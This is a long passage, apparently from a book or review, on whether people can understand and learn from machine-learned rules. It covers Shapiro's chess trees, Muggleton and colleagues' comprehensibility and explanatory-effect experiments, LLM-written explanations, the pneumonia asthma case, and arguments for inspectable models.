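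Shapiro's second endgame was king and pawn against king and rook, with White to move and the pawn one step from promotion. It has 209,718 legal positions, and he found no treatment of it in the chess books he consulted. From 325 examples that experts supplied, he built a set of trees that misclassified 15 positions. He corrected these errors in two hours, while similarly subtle errors had earlier taken him about twenty times as long. The final version classified every position correctly, using nine trees with 108 nodes on four levels.

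Shapiro made the corrections quickly because the program could print each question and its answer. One of his examples has the white king on g8, the pawn on a7, the black king on c7 and the rook on d4. The program prints nineteen questions, starting with whether White wins and including whether Black can use a double attack. The answer on the double attack is yes, because the black king controls the square where the rook would give check. A chess player can confirm this on a board. If the pawn promotes on a8, the rook moves to d8, where it is protected by the black king and attacks both the white king and the new queen. White cannot keep the queen, so the position is not a win.

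This method relies heavily on people. The first endgame took about six weeks of work, at least half of it on special cases in two subproblems. Even if an expert can understand trees that he helped to design, other readers may not.

### Simulating a whole model and understanding its parts

Structured induction makes each part of a model easier to read, but the whole can still be large. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton distinguishes between simulating a whole model and understanding its parts. To simulate a model, a person has to work out its output for a new case by going through its steps. To understand its parts, a person has to know what each input, question or number means. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other:

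| Model | Can people understand its parts? | Can a person simulate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three-clause program for "grandparent" | Yes | Yes |
| Shapiro's nine chess trees | Yes, if they know the chess terms | Yes, with patience |
| Weighted vote of several hundred one-question rules | Yes | Only with long arithmetic |
| Search through every line of play | Yes | No |
| Table of four million chess positions | Only as moves without reasons | Yes, by looking up the position |
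| Large neural network | No | No |

A very large decision tree is hard to place in this table. A person can simulate it for one case because the case follows only one path. Whether people understand its parts depends on the attributes. If the code behind a question is 55 lines long, a reader may be unable to answer the question without a computer, even if it has a clear name.

The strong criterion requires a model's parts to have stated meanings, but it does not require that anyone can simulate the model. Researchers have to test people to find out whether they can.

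### Measuring comprehensibility

Muggleton and colleagues based their measure of comprehensibility on school reading comprehension tests. A child reads a short text and answers questions about it, some of which require inference, and the score is the share of correct answers. Muggleton and colleagues replaced the text with a logic program. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as the mean accuracy with which a person from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, can use it to classify new material drawn at random from the program's domain.

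Under this definition, a program's comprehensibility depends on who reads it. The same clauses may score high among chess players and low among people who have never played. The measure also tests whether readers can simulate the program more than whether they can explain it, because a reader who applies the clauses mechanically can get full marks without being able to say what they are about. Muggleton and colleagues therefore also measured whether readers could give a program its usual name.

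ILP systems can automatically divide a problem into subproblems, as Shapiro's expert did by hand. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe CIGOL and DUCE, another of Muggleton's programs, as the first fully successful algorithms for such structuring. The expert gave each subproblem a meaningful name, but a relation invented by an ILP system has only a label such as p1. The invented relation might help readers by making the program shorter, or hinder them because they first have to work out what p1 means.

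### An experiment with names and invented concepts

In April 2016 Muggleton and colleagues tested cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück who had taken at least one course in Prolog. Of 87 participants, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, leaving 78.

Each student worked through four programs in the same order. The programs defined "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", but each program called its relation simply p. Every program came with a family tree and a list of facts. The researchers varied three things:

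- **Familiar names.** Half of the design used "mother", "father" and ordinary first names. The other half replaced these with q1, q2 and two-letter codes.
- **An invented concept.** Each student saw two of the programs with an extra relation, p1, which meant "parent", and two without it.
- **The timing of naming.** Some students had to suggest a meaningful name for p, and for p1 if it was there, before they answered the questions. Others did so afterwards.

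The students answered seven questions about each program. For five, they had to say whether p held between two given people, and for the other two, they had to list everyone who had that relation to a given person. They saw the program again on the page with the first question or the request for a name. The test was therefore somewhat easier than the definition of comprehensibility requires, since the definition doesn't allow people to see the program again.

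The table shows the length of each program and the results. Length is the number of times a relation name or variable occurs, which is how Muggleton and colleagues define textual complexity.

| Program | Length without p1 | Length with p1 | Students who named p correctly | Mean score, correct name | Mean score, incorrect name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
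| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

For each of the four programs, students who named the program correctly scored higher, and the differences were too large to be due to chance. The few who gave no name usually scored lowest. Wrong names were often too narrow, such as "grandson" for "grandparent", or too broad, such as "related" for "ancestor".

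This does not establish that finding a name causes people to understand a program, because students who were better at logic may have done better at both tasks. If naming helped, the students who had to name the program first should have scored higher, but in general they did not. In an earlier pilot study at Imperial College London, however, about a third of the 16 students made notes, and some wrote meaningful names beside the relations before they answered, without being told to. Muggleton and colleagues suppose that these students found the questions easier that way.

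Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for "grandfather" (p = 0.03, meaning a difference this large would arise about three times in a hundred if names had no effect), though it was close to significant for "great-grandparent" (p = 0.069).

The invented concept did not help in general. For "grandfather" it made the program slightly longer, so there was little reason to expect a benefit. For "great-grandparent" it replaced eight clauses with three and cut the length from 96 to 24, but Muggleton and colleagues found signs of a benefit only among students who worked with unfamiliar names and did not have to name the program first. Those students scored about 1.6 points higher with p1 than without it, a difference that was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09). Muggleton and colleagues count their hypothesis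 about invented concepts as only partially confirmed, which is still generous given such weak evidence.

Length did not predict difficulty well in this experiment. The great-grandparent program was by far the longest without p1, yet it had the highest average score over all 78 students, about 6.2 out of 7. The ancestor program was much shorter and had the lowest, about 4.2. Its definition is recursive, meaning that it refers to itself: x is an ancestor of y if x is a parent of y, or if x is a parent of someone who is an ancestor of y. A reader has to apply the same clause repeatedly and keep track of each step. But every student also saw the ancestor program last, and Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness or loss of motivation may have lowered the scores.

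Students who took longer over the questions tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), so a slow answer may be a rough sign that a reader is confused. Muggleton and colleagues suggest that when a user is slow to name a relation, the learning program could show examples of pairs for which the relation holds.

All of these programs were small and were about a subject that everyone knows. The teaching trials that test Michie's ultra-strong criterion address how well people do with rules for an unfamiliar subject.

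### Leaving out irrelevant detail

A reader who wants to know why a program gave a certain answer may not need the whole program. Many systems can print the rules that led to that answer, but these rules may include conditions that make no difference to the cases at hand. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested two ways to shorten such explanations. They worked with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds the sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules.

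In their example, a flower has a scent if it has spiky leaves, needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. A flower needs water if it lives in water or in mud. If all the flowers under consideration have spiky leaves, that condition doesn't distinguish between them, so one can remove it. The shorter rule is that a flower has a scent if it needs water and has a head larger than its leaves. "Lives in water" and "lives in mud" have the same consequence, so one can cluster them into a single condition, "lives in water or mud".

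Saribatur and colleagues also state when such a simplification is safe. Let P be the program, F the facts about one case, AS the answers that the solver finds, and m the simplification. For every case F in a chosen set χ, it must be true that

m(AS(P ∪ F)) = AS(m(P) ∪ m(F)).

In other words, simplifying the original program's answers must give the same result as running the simplified program on the simplified case. The guarantee covers only the cases in χ. If a flower with smooth leaves turned up later, the shorter rule could wrongly predict a scent.

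The researchers recruited adults online through Prolific and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received full explanations, one received explanations with clustered conditions, one received explanations with irrelevant conditions removed, and one received explanations with both changes. Everyone learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti by rules of this type. For each kind of object, participants studied two positive examples with explanations, then classified three positive and three negative cases without explanations. The paper reports a final sample of 99, but its groups of 19, 19, 15 and 44 total 97.

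Participants who received clustered explanations were more accurate than those who received full ones (p = 0.009), and so were those whose explanations had both clustering and removal (p = 0.016). Removal alone made no significant difference to accuracy. The overall test across the four groups only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so these results need a larger study to confirm them.

The group given both clustering and the removal of irrelevant conditions answered faster than the group with full explanations and the group with clustering alone. Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removal was the main reason. The comparison with the clustering group supports this, since the two groups differed only in removal. But the researchers report no significant gain in speed for the 15 people who had removal alone.

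The clusters had no names, so participants read "water or mud" rather than "wet". They were still more accurate, so grouping conditions can help readers even without a word for the group. Removing conditions did not improve accuracy, perhaps because the full explanations were already simple enough. Saribatur and colleagues also consider that participants may not have realised that the remaining conditions were the ones that distinguished the cases.

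The shorter explanations did not make people significantly more confident, even where they improved accuracy. Across all groups, participants classified 82 per cent of the positive cases correctly but only 70 per cent of the negative ones. Saribatur and colleagues relate this to older findings that negative cases are harder to classify when a concept requires several conditions to hold together. The participants had also studied only positive examples, so they had seen no explanation of why a case might be negative.

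## Do people perform better after studying a machine's rules?

A learner meets Michie's ultra-strong criterion only if people who study its rules do better than people who study the same examples without them. Ai and colleagues call the difference between the two results the explanatory effect. One group studies the examples, a second group studies an explanation of what the machine learned from those examples, and both groups then answer questions about new cases. For a given concept, population and set of examples, the effect is

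E_ex = C_ex − C.

C_ex is the mean accuracy of the people who had the explanation, and C is the mean accuracy of those who had only the examples. If the first group gets 70 per cent of the new cases right and the second gets 55 per cent, the effect is 15 percentage points. A theory is beneficial to that population if its effect is positive and harmful if its effect is negative, but it counts as neither if the difference could easily be due to chance.

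Like comprehensibility, the effect depends on the readers. Rules that help one group may not help another that already knows the subject or can easily work it out.

### An invented chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first test of this kind in December 2016 with 43 cognitive science undergraduates at Osnabrück, who had a good background in Prolog and logic. The students had to imagine working in a laboratory with substances named aa, ab and so on. A list of 21 observations showed which substances turned into which through two reactions, q1 and q2. A second list gave five pairs of substances for which the reaction or chain of reactions was exothermic, meaning it released energy, and five pairs for which it was not.

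The hidden rule was that a chain is exothermic if it has exactly two steps. For example, ac turns into ag through q2, and ag turns into an through q1, so the pair ac and an is exothermic. The pair ad and ai is not exothermic, because they are one step apart, and neither is the pair ab and aq, because they are three steps apart. Muggleton and colleagues had disguised the family tree from their experiment on names, so "exothermic" meant "grandparent". Metagol's version of the rule had four clauses, one for each combination of q1 and q2.

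One group of 22 students studied the two lists without any rules, tried to state the rule themselves, and answered seven questions about other pairs. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven equivalent questions. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, then saw the rules and answered the questions once.

Thirteen of the 22 students tried to write down a rule, and only one found the right one. Another student's rule covered only one of the four combinations, q2 followed by q1. Muggleton and colleagues left the successful student, who had full marks on both tests, out of the averages. The other 21 students' mean score rose from 1.76 out of 7 before they saw Metagol's rules to 5.24 afterwards (p < 0.001). The students who saw the rules straight away scored 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24 (p = 0.119).

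The rise from 1.76 to 5.24 may include some benefit from practice, since the same students took both tests. The explanatory effect instead compares separate groups, which averaged 1.76 and 4.33, a difference of 2.57 points. This is about 3.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Including the excluded student who succeeded would raise the unaided average only to 2.00.

However, five of the seven questions were true-or-false and the other two had four possible answers each, so a student who guessed every time would average 3 out of 7. The unaided group scored well below that, probably because many of its members chose a further option, "don't know". Some of the improvement may have come from students becoming willing to answer once they had a rule to apply. The students who saw the rules straight away scored only 1.33 points above the guessing average.

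### The Island Game

Ai and colleagues moved from classification to game playing, beginning with noughts and crosses. They tested undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They found no consistent effect in any group. The adults already knew the game and had little room to improve, while the pupils, in the researchers' view, had too much information to take in.

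The researchers therefore disguised noughts and crosses as the Island Game, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories, three on each of three islands. Every territory has one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The islands correspond to the rows of a noughts-and-crosses board and the resources to its columns and diagonals, so a winning strategy for one game also wins the other. But players are less likely to recognise noughts and crosses in this form and draw on their experience of it.

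The explanations came from MIPlain, the variant of MIGO that also learns from bad moves. MIPlain had an extra relation in its background knowledge, which gives the number of pairs that a player has. A pair is a line in which the player holds two squares and the third is empty. In English, MIPlain's rules for the first player are roughly:

- **Win in one:** Make a move that leads to a won position.
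- **Win in two:** Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.
- **Win in three:** Make a move that gives you exactly one pair. Your opponent has to block it, and you must then be able to win in two.

MIGO's rule for a win in two refers to the opponent's possible replies, whereas MIPlain's rule requires only counting the pairs on the board after the move.

Participants first chose a move in 15 positions, five for each type of win. They then practised on nine positions, choosing between two moves each time and learning which was right. One group also received an explanation in words and pictures, which applied MIPlain's rule to the position and showed why the wrong move failed. Finally, everyone chose moves in 15 positions that were rotations or reflections of the first set.

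Ninety Mechanical Turk workers took part in the main trial. Ai and colleagues analysed the 58 whose initial scores were within one standard deviation of the average, which excluded people who were already too good to improve and people who had trouble with the interface. Half of the 58 had received explanations.

The explanations made no difference to how well people played positions with a win in one move. For a win in two moves, the group with explanations did better than the group without them (p = 0.028). For a win in three, the two groups started at the same level, but the group with explanations did worse after training (p = 0.005). MIPlain's rules were correct for all three types of position, so a correct rule can still make people play worse.

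The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. Ai and colleagues tested three types of position, and a common correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017. The result for a win in three meets this threshold, but the result for a win in two does not. A parallel trial at the University of Bamberg was too small to settle the question, as only nine students remained in its main analysis, seven with explanations and two without.

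### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", a numerical version of Michie's human window. They propose that a theory helps people only if it is small enough to learn and saves them mental work when they use it.

For their limit on size, Ai and colleagues model a human learner as a version of Metagol that cannot search very many possible programs. They measure the search by Metagol's upper bound, m^n · p^((1+j)n), and take *n* to be the largest number of clauses that everyone in the group can comprehend. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, they estimated *n* as two for the Mechanical Turk workers and four for the students.

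MIPlain used four templates (*m* = 4) and two main relations (*p* = 2), with at most two conditions in a clause (*j* = 2). The limit for the workers is therefore 4² × 2⁶ = 1,024 possible programs, and the limit for the students is 4⁴ × 2¹² = 1,048,576. The full rule for a win in three has seven clauses, which gives 4⁷ × 2²¹, or about 34 billion programs. Ai and colleagues suggest that people who study a theory beyond their limit learn only part of it, and that this partial knowledge causes mistakes.

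The second condition concerns the cost of applying a theory. Ai and colleagues estimate this cost by counting the symbols that a person has to hold in mind at each step. A variable costs 1, and so does the final "true" or "false". A constant costs 1 for each character, and a relation costs 1 plus the cost of everything inside it. Their example is a request for a legal move in a noughts-and-crosses position with three empty squares:

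1. The position consists of the relation "board" and nine squares, each marked x, o or e for empty. It costs 1 + 9 = 10.
2. The request consists of the relation "move", the current position and a variable for the next position. It costs 1 + 10 + 1 = 12.
3. The answer consists of "move" and two complete positions. It costs 1 + 10 + 10 = 21.
4. The final "true" costs 1.
5. The total is 12 + 21 + 1 = 34.

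The researchers compare a theory's cost with that of a program that solves the problem with as few of the given relations as possible. In the Island Game this is MIGO's program, which does without pairs. If a theory costs at least as much to apply as that program, they expect it to bring no benefit. The two conditions fit the results as follows:

| Type of position | Is MIPlain's rule within the size limit? | Is it cheaper to apply than MIGO's? | Result for Mechanical Turk workers |
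|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one | Yes | No, the rules are the same | No difference |
| Win in two | Yes | Yes | Better with explanations |
| Win in three | No | Yes | Worse after explanations |

This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ai and colleagues estimated the size limit from the same trial whose results it is meant to explain, and there are only three results to fit. Their measure of mental effort also treats counting pairs as a single step, although a player has to look along eight lines to do it. Counting the work in that step more realistically would reduce the advantage of MIPlain's rule for a win in two, and might remove it.

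### Teaching one concept before another

If a theory is too large to learn all at once, a teacher might divide it and start with the easier part. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* with merge sort, which sorts items by combining short sorted sequences into longer ones. To merge 4, 6 with 2, 5, for example, one compares the first items, 4 and 2, and takes the smaller, 2. One then compares 4 with 5 and takes 4, then compares 6 with 5 and takes 5. Only 6 is left, so the result is 2, 4, 5, 6.

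A version of Metagol that also minimises computation learned both merging and sorting. Its definition of sorting had three clauses if it already had a definition of merging, and five otherwise. The researchers expected people to benefit in the same way, because a shorter definition leaves them fewer possibilities to search.

Participants had to arrange pieces of fruit by weight. They could not see the weights, but they could compare any two pieces on a balance. The researchers recruited 124 Mechanical Turk workers, gave them a reasoning test and analysed the 79 whose scores were within one standard deviation of the average. Two groups learned merging before sorting, and two learned sorting first. In each pair, one group received explanations of merging based on Metagol's rules, while the other saw blank boxes. Nobody received an explanation of sorting, because this would have revealed merging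 too early to the groups that began with sorting. Each group had 19 or 20 members, and all four took the sorting test last.

The score was Spearman's rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one, which is 1 for a perfect answer. If someone puts six pieces of fruit in the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5, the differences from the correct ranks are 0, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 12. The correlation is 1 − (6 × 12)/(6 × 35) = 0.657. Participants with a negative correlation scored half its absolute value, because someone who sorted the fruit from heaviest to lightest had understood part of the task.

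Participants who learned to merge first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The explanations did not significantly affect merging or sorting, and there was no evidence that they increased the benefit of learning to merge first. Ai and colleagues had predicted from the cognitive window that explanations would not improve merging, because Metagol's rules for it contain no shortcut. Unlike the account of the Island Game, this prediction came before the results. However, with groups of about 20, a small effect would often not be statistically significant.

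The order of teaching may also have mattered simply because it gave some participants more time to forget what they had practised. Those who learned to merge first took the sorting test straight after practising sorting, while the others had lessons on merging in between.

The researchers also compared participants' weighings with the comparisons made by 24 sorting programs to see how participants sorted. Among those who learned to merge first and had no explanations, merge sort matched 2 of 80 answers in training and 16 of 160 in the test. Among those who also had explanations, it matched none of 80 in training and 4 of 160 in the test. The largest increase in this second group was for quicksort, which picks one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier ones. It matched 14 of 80 answers in training and 38 of 160 in the test.

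Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations allowed people to adapt their strategies and perform better. This conclusion seems too strong, because quicksort's share rose by only about six percentage points and a quarter of that group's test answers matched none of the programs. The explanations also did not significantly improve the group's sorting scores. The people who used merge sort most often in the test had received no explanation of merging.

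### Explanations written by language models

In the trials on the Island Game and merge sort, researchers turned the learned rules into readable explanations by hand, which becomes harder as programs grow. In *Teaching Humans Active Learning Strategies via Automated AI Explanations* (2025, since revised), Muggleton and colleagues gave most of this work to language models, neural networks that generate text:

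1. Hopper, an ILP system, learns five programs one after another. The last one chooses the best test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit.
2. Two language models that specialise in programming describe the programs in plain English.
3. Another language model combines the descriptions into a single explanation for people without technical knowledge.
4. Three language models score the explanations, using an answer written by hand for reference.
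5. The researchers check the best-scoring quarter and choose the explanations that participants will read.

Participants had to find the one faulty gate in a circuit whose bulb had gone out. They could connect a power supply at one of several points. If the bulb came on, the fault lay before that point, and otherwise it lay elsewhere. The best test is the one that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split yields 1 bit of information, by the same entropy measure that ID3 uses. A two-six split yields 0.81 bits, and a one-seven split yields 0.54.

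After three practice phases, participants chose tests for 15 problems, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes, and finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works for all three subjects. The explanations appeared only during the practice with circuits, so the other ten problems tested whether people could transfer what they had learned.

The first version of the paper describes a trial with 100 people recruited through Prolific. The researchers excluded 17 who took more than a minute per problem on average, which left 58 with explanations and 25 without. They found no significant difference between the groups for circuits (p = 0.13), water pipes (p = 0.47) or lists (p = 0.15). Their statistical test treated each person's answers as independent, which usually makes it easier to find a difference by mistake, but they still found none.

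The revised version reports on 150 recruits. The researchers analysed 144 of them, in groups of 40, 62 and 42, comparing self-study with the language models' explanations and with short explanations written by experts. The language models' explanations again gave no gain over self-study. The experts' explanations helped participants who were stronger at the start, but this result comes from an exploratory analysis, which can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Comparing enough subgroups will eventually produce a difference by chance.

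These results do not rule out a modest benefit. Comparing groups of 40 to 60 people is likely to detect a difference only if it is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. The scoring may also have left little room for improvement. If the best available test split eight possible faults evenly, a participant who chose a test that split them two and six would still score 0.81 out of 1. In the first version, participants did much better than random choice, and the researchers concede that the task may have been too easy or the practice phases enough to teach it.

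The language models that scored the explanations nevertheless preferred those written by language models. In the first version, they also gave lower marks to the handwritten explanations from the Island Game and merge-sort trials, which they considered less accessible and less educational. The handwritten explanations are much shorter. Their advice on choosing a test, which is 38 words long, is to pick the test for which the smaller of the two groups of gates is largest. The language model's version gives the same advice in more than 300 words, under several headings. It also introduces four named tools, including a "Circuit Divider" and a "Group Size Calculator", which a reader has to remember as well as the strategy.

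High scores did not guarantee that an explanation was correct. The three judges gave scores of 8, 6 and 9 to one rejected explanation, which described counting the gates before and after each test point along a single path. This method fails in circuits with branches.

One explanation that participants did read, about how a test divides the gates into two groups, also seems to describe the strategy incorrectly. In the handwritten answer, the first group contains every gate whose output all leads to the test point. The language model's version reverses the direction, so the group contains every gate that draws its power only from the test point. Both versions divide a simple chain the same way, but they differ on a circuit in the paper's appendix, where gates 1 and 2 both supply gate 3. Suppose a participant connects power just after gate 1 and the bulb comes on. Gate 1 must be faulty, and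 the handwritten method isolates it. But no gate draws power only from that point, so the language model's method would leave all five gates under suspicion. The researchers had checked this explanation and judged it correct. Its error may have contributed to the lack of improvement, along with the length of the text.

### Applying a rule and understanding it

As in the experiment on names, a student could answer the chemistry questions by looking for two reactions that matched one of Metagol's clauses, without noticing that the four clauses together mean "two steps apart". A question about chains of three steps would have been a better test of understanding, because students would have had to extend the rules, not just apply them.

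The Island Game trials came closer to testing understanding, because some participants had to explain their moves in writing. The researchers counted an answer as high quality if it correctly stated every condition in MIPlain's rule in the right order, or connected conditions by cause and effect. For a win in two, 2 of 37 answers from Mechanical Turk workers who received explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from those who did not. Among the Bamberg students, the figures were 9 of 23 and 1 of 9. Nobody gave a high-quality answer for a win in three. The researchers asked mainly about moves that had been wrong or slow, so these figures probably understate what participants knew. Even so, the explanations improved the Mechanical Turk workers' play for a win in two without much improving their ability to explain why a move was good.

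Only the chemistry experiment showed people the rules as the machine printed them, and its participants had studied Prolog. The Mechanical Turk workers in the Island Game trial read English sentences and looked at pictures that researchers had prepared from MIPlain's rules, so their improvement on win-in-two positions depended on the researchers as well as on the learner. These trials provide no evidence that people without training in logic benefit from a printed logic program.

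In all four studies, the researchers knew a correct answer before the machine found it. They could have explained the grandparent rule, the double threat or the merging procedure themselves, and participants would presumably have benefited just as much. Michie's criterion does not exclude such cases, but he was interested in subjects such as chess endgames, where even experts lacked the concepts. Later researchers came closer to that situation when they tried to teach chess grandmasters concepts taken from AlphaZero, a neural network that plays chess.

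Because the answers were known, researchers could also make sure the rules were right. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that people can be expected to improve only if the machine has learned effectively. Rules learned from noisy data may be partly wrong, and a person who understands such a rule perfectly will repeat its mistakes. The explanatory effect could then be negative even if the rule is short and easy to apply.

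## Why require that a learned model be inspectable?

An inspectable model is one that a suitably trained person can read, check and trace from input to output. There are four main arguments for requiring this. The first is that people who can read a learned rule have a chance to notice its mistakes, though they may also adopt them. The others are that operators need to understand the systems they control, that people should be able to share what machines discover, and that anyone affected by a decision should be able to contest it. Critics answer that careful testing can replace understanding, and experiments suggest that showing people how a model works can make them worse at catching its errors.

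### A dangerous pattern in the pneumonia data

In the mid-1990s a group of institutions compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which gives each named feature a single weight. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

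A third method, less accurate than the networks, learned rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account from inside the project, the researchers showed this rule to the doctors, who thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so they usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that these patients died at a lower rate than the general population. Caruana (2017) adds in slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

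The data therefore showed which patients died after treatment, but the hospitals wanted to know which would be in danger without it. A hospital relying on a model that rated asthmatics as low-risk might have sent them home. Testing on unseen patients could not expose the problem, because asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care and the model correctly predicted few deaths among them. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana notes that the uncorrected model works well for health insurers and needs repair only before it is used to guide treatment.

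The researchers could delete the asthma rule and leave the other rules alone. They could also correct the logistic regression, which had learned the same pattern, by changing the asthma weight from negative to positive or to zero. A weight is as easy to repair as a rule if it belongs to one named feature. In a neural network, asthma's influence is spread over many weights that also serve other features, so there is no single number to change. The researchers had only inferred from the other models that the network had learned the asthma pattern. They could still have corrected this by retraining the network without asthmatics, removing the asthma feature, or relabelling asthmatics as patients who died. But they rejected the network because they did not know what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so the network might have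 learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a type of model that adds up separate risk scores. They used data on 14,199 patients, each described by 46 features. The model's total score is

s = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j).

Here β₀ is a constant, each f_j is the contribution of one feature, and each f_ij is the contribution of a pair of features. The predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), as in a logistic unit. A doctor can view each single feature's contribution as a graph and each pair's as a coloured map.

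For example, a total of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent, close to the average in the data. If asthma contributed −0.5 to the score of an otherwise average patient, the total would be −2.7 and the predicted risk 6.3 per cent. Setting the contribution to zero would restore the 10 per cent, and changing it to +0.5 would raise the risk to 15.4 per cent. Setting it to zero only requires a doctor to recognise that the pattern is misleading, but choosing a positive value requires an estimate of how dangerous asthma is without treatment, which the data do not show.

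The new model also assigned lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the cause, but they recommend investigating before anyone changes the model. The graph for heart rate showed that 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, and nobody had one between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently entered zero for every normal value.

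Inspection can miss errors because readers notice only what looks wrong to them. The asthma rule contradicted what doctors believed, but a false rule that seemed plausible might have gone unnoticed. The 1990s project also had readable models, yet nobody recognised the problems with lung disease and chest pain at the time. Even when nobody can work out a model's behaviour by reading its parts, one could look for such patterns by changing a patient's asthma entry from yes to no and comparing the two predictions.

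Such tests would find the asthma pattern if someone thought to run them, but 46 features also make 1,035 possible pairs to try, plus larger combinations. The additive model has only 56 contributions, 46 for single features and ten for pairs, and a doctor can examine them all. This advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues used 3,956 features in a second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They showed the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients rather than trying to present the whole model. This may explain a prediction well, but it doesn't let a doctor check everything the model has learned.

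### Operators who have to intervene

A decade before the pneumonia project, Michie and Johnston (1984) made a different argument for readable systems in *The Creative Computer*. They assumed that something would eventually go wrong in any automated system and a person would have to step in. People who did not understand what the system was doing would act too late or do the wrong thing. Because systems were becoming too complex for their operators to understand, Michie and Johnston concluded that designers should sacrifice some performance to keep them within the human window. They thought this loss acceptable because computers, unlike people, were getting cheaper.

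Michie and Johnston's main illustration is Thompson's table for the endgame of queen against rook. Play from the table repeatedly separated the rook from its king, which chess players learn never to do. Michie and Johnston imagine two supervisors whose factory or air-defence system does something equally strange. They must decide whether the system has found an unusual solution or broken down, and a table of answers gives them no way to tell. Even a system that is always right could cause trouble, because its supervisors might override a correct decision that looked absurd. Michie and Johnston therefore want decisions to be "not only scrutable but refutable".

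More information does not necessarily help. A chess program could print every position it searched, but nobody could read a million of them. In Michie and Johnston's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, the operators made more mistakes because alarms, meter readings and print-outs overwhelmed them.

Michie and Johnston require openness only where people and machines must solve a difficult problem together, and where lives or the economy depend on the result. They concede that opacity is not really a problem for tasks of low to middling complexity, since a manager has little reason to question a scheduling program that does what he wants. They also report that one program for diagnosing abdominal pain could save lives, but doctors used it only under pressure from their superiors because they did not trust a system that could not explain itself.

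Some of their evidence fits the argument poorly. They describe three false alerts of a Soviet missile attack sent to American forces within eight months in 1979 and 1980. By their own account, an operator had loaded a training tape by mistake in the first case, and a single circuit had failed in the second. Borning (1987) traces the alerts of June 1980 to a failed chip in a computer that passed on the results of sensor analysis. None of the alerts came from a program's faulty inference, so a readable model would not have prevented them. The officers did need to find out why the system was reporting missiles, but that required tracing a message back to the sensors, which is much easier than understanding a learned model.

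Michie and Johnston also predicted that, unless technologists changed course, the computers of the 1990s would become unusable. Computers did become much more complex, but far more people used them. This counts against the broad claim that people lose control of systems too complex for them to understand, though it is little evidence about the rare emergencies in critical systems that worried Michie and Johnston most.

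A readable model may not be enough in those emergencies either. Bainbridge (1983), writing about industrial automation, points out that operators can devise new strategies for unusual situations only if they know the process well. People develop this knowledge by using it and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily if they use it often. An operator who mostly watches a machine gets little of this practice, so she may be unable to take over from the controller even if she has read every rule in it.

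Operators also need to know what the controller is currently doing. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine, and the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit and could no longer keep the aircraft stable. A pilot can understand how an autopilot corrects a turn without noticing how large a correction it is making. Michie's argument therefore supports inspectable models as one part of human control, alongside regular practice and displays that show when a system is close to its limits.

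### Knowledge that people can share

When a learner stores its knowledge only in weights, people can use its answers but cannot teach the knowledge to one another, criticise it or build on it. Muggleton and colleagues cite Kenneth Forbus, who proposed building "software social organisms". These would have to be comprehensible, because they could take part in human society only if they communicated efficiently with people.

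Muggleton and colleagues also cite William Clancey's criticism of MYCIN, a medical expert system made of if-then rules. Clancey doubted that people other than the author could modify, justify or teach from a loosely structured collection of rules. Symbolic form may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for sharing knowledge, which is consistent with the mixed results of the teaching trials.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, makes the much stronger claim that AI must go beyond weak learning, in Michie's sense, to be truly useful in society. It classes AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading human Go players, as a weak learner. AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample, because it is also a weak learner, yet its predicted protein structures are useful to biologists who could not explain how it found them.

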